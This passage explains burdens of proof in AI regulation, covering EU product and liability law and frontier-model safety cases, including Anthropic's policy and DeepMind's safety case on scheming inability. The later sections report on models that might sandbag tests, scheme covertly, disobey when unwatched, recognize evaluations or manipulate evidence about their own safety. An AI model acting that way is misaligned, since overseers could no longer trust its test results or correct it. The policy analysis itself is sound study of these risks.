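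### Does a shifted burden punish legitimate secrecy?

Organisations often have good reasons for secrecy. An exam supplier that published exactly how its software detects cheating would help students to cheat, and an employer that opened its hiring files would reveal private information about the people it hired. If withholding such information helps to create a presumption of discrimination, an organisation that has done nothing wrong may have to choose between disclosing it and losing the case.

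Speech Design's refusal to disclose information did not defeat its case, and the university won by producing login records, without revealing how Proctorio's software worked. An organisation can often defend a secret system by showing its results, which usually reveal much less than its code. If a judge needs to see inside the system, the court could follow the procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the company shows its secrets to the judge and not to its competitors. But that ruling concerned the right to an explanation under the GDPR, so discrimination claimants can't assume that every national court will follow the same procedure.

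When a judge inspects evidence privately, the claimant can't challenge it. The judge may also miss something in a credit model that a statistician working for the claimant would notice. The court could appoint a neutral expert, or let the claimant's expert examine the material under a duty of confidentiality.

The objection is strongest for an organisation that has no records to show. Data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. If the university had deleted its login records before Pocornie complained, it might have lost even though the software had treated her no worse than anyone else. A small employer that buys a hiring tool and never receives its detailed results would be in the same position. The shifted burden is easiest to defend when the organisation knew in advance which records it would need and could lawfully have kept them.

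## EU product rules: documentation before sale, presumed defects after harm

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the sale and use of AI systems, specifies in advance which records companies must keep. It classes many hiring and credit-scoring systems as "high-risk". Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must document that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is usually the developer, or a company that sells the system under its own name.

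A second EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, applies after a product has hurt someone. In some circumstances it requires courts to presume that the product was defective.

### What a provider must do before sale

Suppose a company wants to sell a tool that scores job applicants. Under the AI Act, it must:

1. identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable
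2. test the tool against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand
3. write technical documentation that covers the design, the data and the test results, including any measures of possible discrimination
4. set up a quality management system
5. check that the tool meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment
6. sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database.

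The second step would have helped in the dispute over Upstart's lending model, because nobody had agreed beforehand how much accuracy the company should give up to make the model fairer. But the provider chooses its own thresholds, so it can set ones it expects to meet.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the documentation must "demonstrate" that the system complies, so the provider has a burden of production. Providers of hiring and credit systems don't have to persuade anyone else before the sale, though, because the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* requires them to assess themselves. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, an outside assessor is compulsory only for certain biometric ones, mainly when the provider has not fully applied official technical standards. AI built into regulated products such as medical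 devices follows the assessment procedure for those products, which often requires an outside assessor.

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists the three checks in the self-assessment. The provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the system as the documentation describes. A drug company, by contrast, has to convince a regulator before it can sell a drug.

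Self-assessment has practical advantages, since outside assessors cost money and may be scarce. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* lists their limited capacity among the common criticisms of the Act, along with redundant documentation and high compliance costs. An authority can still ask for the file later, which gives the provider some reason to do the work properly.

A provider may also decide that its system is not high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. It can't decide this if the system profiles people, as most tools that score applicants probably do. The provider must write down its reasons before the sale and register the system, and an authority can challenge the classification.

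### Standards that create a presumption

Some of the Act's requirements are vague. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and engineers could reasonably disagree about what that means. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985 many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write.

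A committee called JTC 21 is writing the standards for the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU officials attend its meetings but do not draft the standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone assessing a system that follows the standard must then presume it complies with the Act, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as Mishcon's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* quotes the rule.

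Suppose a standard tells providers of hiring tools how to test for differences between women and men but doesn't cover age. A provider that follows it gets the presumption for its tests on sex but not for any tests on age. An authority can still try to disprove the presumption by showing that the system breaks the Act or that the standard is inadequate.

That could be hard, because the authority would be arguing against a document that specialists wrote and the Commission approved. A weak standard would make enforcement harder against every provider that followed it. Authorities and providers would both benefit from a precise standard, because they would know which tests to expect. Without one, they could argue about what accuracy is "appropriate" and never settle it, as happened when Upstart and its monitor argued about 4.8 points.

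### What an authority must show

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies. The article doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient. If the authority finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. The measure stands if neither the Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months.

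The authority has to establish a breach, but it doesn't have to show that the system discriminated against anyone, because a missing risk assessment or test report is itself a breach. Massachusetts took a similar approach against Earnest when it treated the lack of testing as a fault.

Article 82 of the EU AI Act lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act if it finds that the system still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must show that the system is dangerous and can't rely on missing paperwork. The European Commission then reviews whether the authority's measures were justified.

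The file could also help in discrimination cases. Public bodies that enforce equality law can ask the market surveillance authority for a provider's documentation, and that authority must obtain it from the provider if necessary. A rejected applicant has no such right, so her access to this evidence would depend on an equality body taking up her case.

### The rules now start in December 2027

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify its digital laws. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than before.

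European Union lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. It would have been awkward to make companies demonstrate compliance before anyone had settled how they should do it. But the delay means that until late 2027 a company selling a hiring tool doesn't have to produce any of this documentation.

Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a credit model in November 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, August 2, 2030. A provider might even delay replacing an old model with a fairer one, because the replacement could be subject to the full rules.

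The omnibus made bias testing easier by letting both providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. They may do so only under strict conditions and if other data would not work. The change weakens one excuse for guessing applicants' ethnicity from their names, a practice the ICO criticized in Britain. But the new permission for deployers does not oblige them to test.

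### Harm the Product Liability Directive covers

An injured person can claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), but not under the AI Act. The directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the EU market from December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs products sold earlier. A manufacturer is liable even if it was careful, so the claimant has to prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

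Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a claimant can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. The directive excludes property used only for work and, according to its preamble, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses. Erin Kistler therefore could not use it to claim for a lost job, nor could a borrower whom a credit model wrongly refused. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money.

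A rejected applicant who became clinically depressed might argue that she had suffered psychological harm. She would still have to show that the hiring tool was unsafe, not just unfair, which seems difficult.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a complete count of those that have. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. People injured in a country that misses the deadline can't normally enforce the directive against a private company, although courts must read existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

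### How a claimant gets the evidence

Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can request disclosure. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate.

The manufacturer may have to compile a new document from its records, and the court can require it to present technical evidence in a form people can understand. Trade secrets do not automatically justify a refusal, but a judge can protect them, for example by letting only a few people see the documents or attend the hearing. The manufacturer can also ask for the claimant's evidence if it shows that it needs that evidence.

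This would remove only some of the obstacles in *Mobley v. Workday*. Under the preamble, courts are to protect communications with lawyers, so a company might still keep privileged tests secret. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If a developer stores records that belong to its customers, a court would have to decide whether those records are at the developer's disposal. Mobley's request failed on a similar question.

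### When a court presumes a defect

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but creates five presumptions that can help her.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
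| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

Under the directive, a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply with a disclosure order. This first presumption is stronger than the rule in Galina Meister's case, where an employer's silence was only one fact among several and she lost.

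The second links the directive to the AI Act. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that can't record its own operation although the law requires it to. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log their operation, so a missing log could become evidence of a defect. Because the omnibus postpones the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, claimants can't use them in this way until they start to apply.

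The last presumption matters most for systems that nobody can explain. The preamble lists machine learning as one source of complexity. A claimant has to argue that proving her case is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works. She then only has to show that a defect or causal link is "likely", whereas many national courts usually require a high degree of probability.

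European Union lawmakers wrote that this avoids reversing the burden of proof, because the claimant still has to show something first. That is true of the first step, but once the presumption applies, the manufacturer loses on that point unless it disproves the presumed fact. The directive also doesn't define "likely". In Ireland, the lighter test may make little difference, because civil courts already ask only what is more likely than not.

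### A case about an insulin app

Suppose Lena, who has diabetes, uses an AI app released in March 2027 that recommends insulin doses. One evening it recommends 9 units, although she usually takes 4 for a similar meal. She takes 9, her blood sugar drops sharply, and she falls and breaks her hip.

Lena sues and shows the court her hospital records, a screenshot of the recommendation and her usual doses. That makes her claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose the app's log for that evening, its test results and its records of similar incidents. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. Too much insulin typically causes very low blood sugar, so the court would probably also presume that the defect caused her harm.

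Now suppose the company discloses everything. The log shows what data the app received and that it answered "9", but neither side's experts can explain why. The incident records are more useful. On 10,000 evenings the app recommended more than twice a user's normal dose, and 40 of those evenings ended in a severe collapse in blood sugar. On 10,000 comparable evenings with normal recommendations, there were 10. If the evenings really are comparable, the chance that a collapse after a large dose was due to that dose is

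(40 − 10) / 40 = 75%

A court that normally requires near certainty might reject Lena's claim on that figure. Under the last presumption in the table, 75% should be enough for the causal link. The app's large recommendations also came with four times the usual risk, so the app was probably less safe than its users could expect.

The company can rebut the presumptions by showing that the app tends to recommend large doses after large meals, which are riskier anyway, so the comparison is unfair. It could also show that 9 units was a sensible dose for the reading the app received, or that something else caused the collapse. Or it could deny that the case was too difficult to prove in the ordinary way.

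If the log shows that Lena entered her meal twice by mistake, the company has a better argument but could still lose. Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable use, and users sometimes enter things twice. A safe app might have asked whether she had eaten two dinners. The court could still reduce her compensation if she was careless.

The company also has some separate defences, which it must prove. One is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the company controlled the app. This defence fails if someone could have discovered the defect, even if nobody could have explained it, so a model's opacity alone is not enough. Here the pattern was in the company's own incident records. Member states may exclude this defence for some products.

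A manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from software under its control, including its own updates. It would therefore not help the company to prove that the app was safe in March and became dangerous after an update in June.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of the duty of care if that party refused. In some cases courts could also have presumed that the fault caused what the system did. The proposal could have helped people discriminated against in hiring, whom the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

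The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was also part of its drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. After several incidents involving AI agents in 2026, some politicians asked for it back. One of them, the Italian socialist MEP Brando Benifei, discussed the gaps it had left in Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

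The European Parliament debated the question in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

Neither argument fully addresses the gap. The revised Product Liability Directive already treats an AI system that injures someone much like an exploding charger. It leaves out people who lost a job, a loan or money, but a charger's manufacturer would not owe them anything under product liability either. Kokalari's rulebook does not compensate anyone, and its requirements for hiring and credit systems have not started to apply. People claiming discrimination still have the shifted burden of proof in equality law, but not the court-ordered disclosure that the withdrawn proposal would have added.

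### Do the presumptions ask too much of manufacturers?

A manufacturer can reasonably object that machine learning is complex for its own engineers too. If nobody can explain why the app recommended 9 units, the company may be unable to disprove a defect, just as Lena was unable to prove one. It could then have to pay for injuries its product did not cause.

Suppose 100 injured people each show a 60% chance that a defective AI system hurt them. If courts require near certainty, all 100 lose, including about 60 whom the system hurt. If courts presume the defect and the causal link, and no manufacturer can rebut them, all 100 win, including about 40 whom the system didn't hurt. But if the manufacturers kept logs that cleared them in 30 of those 40 cases, they would pay wrongly in only 10.

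The consumer's best reply is that the manufacturer decides what the system records, can test it before sale, and can spread the cost of mistakes across all its customers. Lena can't do any of these things. The reply is weaker against a small company that can't get insurance. The directive gives such companies little protection against claims by injured people, though a larger manufacturer that uses a small company's software can agree not to recover the compensation from that company. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

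The documentation duties are harder to judge because most of their cost comes before anyone knows whether a system is harmful. A company that has tested its hiring tool properly will already have written much of the required file. The rule is largely meant to make companies that haven't done such tests pay for them. The objection about redundancy is stronger where several EU laws require similar documents for the same product, an overlap the omnibus is meant to reduce.

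## The proposal that frontier developers must show their systems are safe

Under the AI Act, a company that sells a hiring tool mostly checks its own work. Some researchers want to require more of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer would have to show that a system is safe enough before releasing it, and missing or unclear evidence would count against release.

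Under most versions of the proposal, the developer must make a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case starts from a presumption that the system is unsafe, which the developer has to overcome.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case has four parts. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an imaginary AI model:

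- the claim: the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 people or more is below 1 in 10 million a year
- the setting: anyone with a free account can use the model through the company's servers, and an AI monitor reports suspected abuse to staff
- the argument: the model is not capable enough to cause such an event
- the evidence: tests for dangerous abilities, reports by outside testers, and forecasts of how much the model could improve after release.

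Nobody could confirm that claim by trial. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the same reasoning, confirming this claim would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. The developer therefore has to argue from tests that take weeks to conclusions about the risk of disasters that have never happened.

Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific possibilities that would invalidate a step in the argument if they were true. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because it didn't help a novice make a dangerous virus in tests. That step fails if the model hid its ability during the tests, or if a thief could copy the model and retrain it.

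### Safety cases in British industry

Engineers once relied mainly on detailed design rules to show that a plant or a train was safe. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave companies little reason to look for dangers the rules did not cover. In 1988, explosions on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases.

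Britain has also used safety cases for nuclear sites, onshore petrochemical plants and railways. Buhl and colleagues explain that in these industries a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. The Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys.

There is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work. They can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people behind its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger.

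### From nuclear plants to AI models

The proposal for AI took shape in 2023 and 2024. Some of the people who were testing models for dangerous abilities at the time assumed that a developer could release a model if the testers found nothing wrong. That put the burden of proof on a few testers with limited access.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes reversing the burden of proof. A regulator would list categories of risk and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to show that it stayed below every limit. The paper's example limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of human control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

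These figures are only illustrations, but any limit implies a view about costs. Under the break-even calculation for burdens of proof, a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if the harm would be about 100,000 times as bad as holding back the model. If holding it back costs $1 billion, the harm would have to cost about $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output. That estimate may be right for a catastrophe that kills much of humanity. But the same limit would be far too strict for a $500 million disaster, because the expected loss would be only $5,000, compared with $1 billion for holding back the model.

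A limit that low is also very hard to meet. Suppose a developer's argument, if sound, shows that the risk is practically zero. The regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The risk is then

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

which is ten times the limit. For US nuclear reactors, the designer must show that damage to the core would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can build up that estimate from the measured failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable parts to measure.

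Wasil and colleagues would let developers support a safety argument with evidence about a model's behaviour, inner workings and training, and about the company's security and readiness for emergencies. In one proposed test, a developer gets 100 models that behave identically, an unknown number of which will disobey when it seems that nobody is watching. The developer has to find those models by examining their inner workings. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' inner workings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

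That year, Joshua Clymer and others sorted the possible arguments that a system is safe into four kinds. The developer can argue inability (the system can't do serious harm), control (safeguards would stop it), trustworthiness (it reliably won't) or deference (other AI systems have verified that it won't). Buhl and colleagues expected developers to start with inability, because there were no well-established methods for supporting the other three.

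### Safety cases or fixed rules

A regulator could instead list the tests and safeguards that every developer must use. Buhl and colleagues accept that fixed rules have advantages. The rules are public and fairly short, so outsiders can see whether the regulator applies them consistently, and companies can usually comply more cheaply.

If the regulator set the tests itself, it would have to know which ones are good enough, and its rules could soon be out of date. A safety case leaves that work to the developer, who knows more about the system. But the regulator then has to judge a long technical document that the public may never see. A weak case might pass, and a regulator that relies on the industry for expertise might become too friendly with it.

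Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit frontier AI because the technology changes quickly and only a few well-funded companies develop it. As regulators learned what worked, they could turn it into fixed rules for later models with similar abilities. That division seems sensible, provided the regulator can hire people able to find the flaws in a safety case.

### Three demands that people often merge

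"Developers must prove their models are safe" can mean that a developer has to produce evidence (the burden of production), persuade a reviewer (the burden of persuasion), or get permission before release. If a review takes four months, the developer can sell the model during that time unless it needs permission. A regulator could also ask for a safety case before release but judge it only after an accident, to decide whether the developer had been negligent.

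California's SB 1047 shows how much these demands can differ. The version that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 required the developer of a very large model to decide, before training it, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or would come close to having one. The developer then had to certify its reasons to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

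The developer did not have to persuade the office or wait for its approval. If it could not make the determination, it could still train the model, but it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. A developer with doubts therefore had good reason to accept these safeguards instead of certifying a determination that might be wrong.

Wiener's bill changed a great deal before the governor vetoed it in September 2024. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the final text would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to do so led to harm.

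Later state laws require less. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, says that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, California can also penalize a large developer for violating its own framework, but the state must prove the violation, and developers can draft frameworks that are hard to violate.

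| Rule | Must the developer persuade a reviewer? | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear licence | Yes | The operator gets no licence |
| SB 1047, first version | No | The developer must add safeguards |
| SB 1047, final version | No | The developer can release the model but may have to pay for harm it carelessly causes |
| SB 53 | No | The developer can release the model if it follows its own framework |

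All four rules require some evidence, so a supporter and an opponent of "proof of safety" may both accept the burden of production and disagree only about the rest.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic voluntarily took on much of the burden. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. One set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3, was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

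Anthropic had been able to rule out that ability in its earlier models. It could not do so for its new model, Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the ability. It released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these make the model harder to misuse and its files harder to steal. Anthropic said its policy let it apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and that it might remove the protections if it later found the model was below the threshold.

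Anthropic presumed that its model was dangerous until it could show otherwise. Because it was in doubt, it added extra safeguards, as the first version of SB 1047 provided, and still released the model to customers. It later said that the costs had been reasonable.

But Anthropic set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. Eight days before the release, it had also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but no outsider had to approve the change.

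### How Anthropic's policy has changed

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it explained that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low. But the tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

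On that evidence, an authority that had to prove the model dangerous would lose, and so would a developer that had to prove it safe without safeguards.

Earlier that month, Anthropic (2026) faced the same difficulty when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

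Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says that every frontier developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. However, the company will not bind itself to this standard unless other developers do too. It reasons that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will determine the pace of development.

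Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. If close competitors lack such measures, the policy permits a delay but does not require one.

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and a trust that oversees the company must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if a model can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and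 can publish their criticism, but they can't stop a release. In February 2026 Anthropic said that none of its models yet required outside review.

Anthropic now publishes much more of its reasoning, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. The section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, contains eight numbered claims and a list of ways they could be wrong. For example, models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This could catch mistakes, but Anthropic warns that AI systems may become able to manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

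In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, welcomes the extra transparency in the February rewrite and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But GovAI notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and it fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic has increased its burden of production but dropped the general rule that it must stop if it can't meet the burden of persuasion.

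### Where other developers and governments stand

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Outside reviewers have since examined a safety case from Google DeepMind. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, was researching safety cases for AI in 2024.

The newest proposals give outsiders more access to evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, recommends similar steps to other companies. This access improves the evidence, but someone still has to decide which side loses if the evidence remains unclear.

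Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's call for a law that would also make testing mandatory, by government agencies or organizations they license. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Developers would have to produce evidence and submit to tests, but on this wording the government would apparently have to show that the risk was unacceptable. That would demand less of developers than the proposal by Wasil and colleagues. Drafters of federal bills also have to decide who must prove what.

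### Would the rule amount to a ban?

Critics of the proposal say that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe. They argue that requiring proof would therefore either ban AI development or lead developers to write thousands of pages that satisfy officials without protecting anyone.

A safety case doesn't have to rule out all risk, and the developer can limit who can use the system. A company that can't defend giving a model to anyone with a free account might be able to defend giving it to 200 vetted laboratories whose use it monitors.

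Supporters largely concede that developers cannot yet show the most dangerous systems to be safe. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with significant dangerous capabilities, and that developers should not deploy such systems until they could assure it. That is a ban until the science exists, and supporters should call it one. It may still be justified if the possible harm is large enough. A law could require permission only for the worst risks. For lesser dangers, it could require safeguards when the evidence is inconclusive, which is how Anthropic handled Opus 4.

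A ban in one country could also help less careful developers elsewhere catch up. Stanton reports that Amodei would combine regulation with limits on China's access to advanced chips and data centres. Those limits might slow Chinese developers, but they would not make them write safety cases.

### Does the rule favour large companies?

The fixed cost of a safety case is a greater burden for a small company. If a safety case costs $20 million, that is 2% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, but 20% for one that spends $100 million. Large companies can also afford lawyers and former officials who know what regulators look for.

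Supporters usually answer concerns about the cost to small companies by saying that the rule would cover only large ones. Buhl and colleagues think frontier developers could bear the cost, because training frontier models is so expensive that few small companies attempt it. Ordinary start-ups would be exempt, but a new company about to become a serious rival would face the full cost as soon as it crossed the threshold. A regulator could reduce that cost by publishing example safety arguments and accepting one safety case for a group of similar systems.

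The rule would also be harder on developers that let anyone download their models. They can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release, so they could hardly rely on a control argument. That is fair if the danger is real, since those safeguards are missing, but otherwise the rule would push customers towards companies that keep their models on their own servers.

### Do its supporters have an interest in it?

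Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published his proposals less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. A law that requires what Anthropic already does would cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. Researchers who recommend safety cases also recommend more investment in research on them, and auditors would gain customers.

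Supporters' interest in the rule is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make the claims false. Companies that oppose the rule have an interest too, since they would avoid the cost and the delay. It is more useful to ask whether supporters accept burdens themselves. Lotz reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using certain new models to improve later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

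These steps put Anthropic at a disadvantage in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose to take them and can stop. Amodei himself says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and that applies to judging safety cases too. The conflict of interest is a good reason for someone outside the industry to decide whether a safety case is adequate.

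### Models, uses or companies

Another objection is that the law should regulate how people use AI models rather than the models themselves. A bank that used a model to refuse loans would then have to justify the refusals, and the developer would be free to experiment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think regulating the use of AI works as a first resort for frontier systems. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users have little chance of noticing, and they may be the ones it deceives. Rules on use can also apply very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert.

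Critics also object to rules that apply to particular models. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. In the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly would not have been covered. A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability, but that would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

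Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, for example any that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A safety case for a single model can miss risks that arise elsewhere in the company. Suppose a developer has one model that acts skilfully on its own but has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each could pass its own safety case even if the two would be dangerous together. A company can also leak a valuable secret or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, however safe its models are.

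A safety case can cover a whole company, though. Wasil and colleagues ask for evidence about security and safety culture, and Anthropic's risk reports cover many models. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify what a covered company would have to prove. They think the main task for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. This makes a strong case for the burden of production but doesn't settle the burden of persuasion.

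## Google DeepMind's safety case and the outside review of it

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and eight co-authors at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's leading model. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This is an inability argument, so DeepMind did not try to show that the model's aims were good.

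Outside safety engineers and AI researchers examined the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reported important gaps in it.

### The argument in five claims

DeepMind's reasoning comes down to five claims:

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled people. Ordinary oversight stops everyone else, and the company will oversee the model at least as closely as its staff.
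2. The model would also need basic situational awareness, which means knowing enough about its own circumstances and being able to use that knowledge.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't that stealthy, because it did worse than people on tests of stealth.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks basic situational awareness, because it failed tests of that too.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

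If claims 1 and 2 are both true, DeepMind needs only one of claims 3 and 4 to be true. How much safety margin this provides depends on whether the same flaw could undermine both. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1% if the errors are independent, but could be close to 10% if a single flaw would undermine both.

One such flaw could be sandbagging, where a model does badly on a test on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. Barrett and colleagues point out that this makes the argument partly circular, because a model aware enough to recognize a test could also fail it deliberately.

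### What the tests showed

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers thought two of the stealth tests gave real evidence that the model lacked the ability. Two others gave weak evidence that it had the ability. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, although the reviewers thought the test measured persuasion more than stealth. DeepMind admitted that it had compared the model with very few people and that those people's results were noisy.

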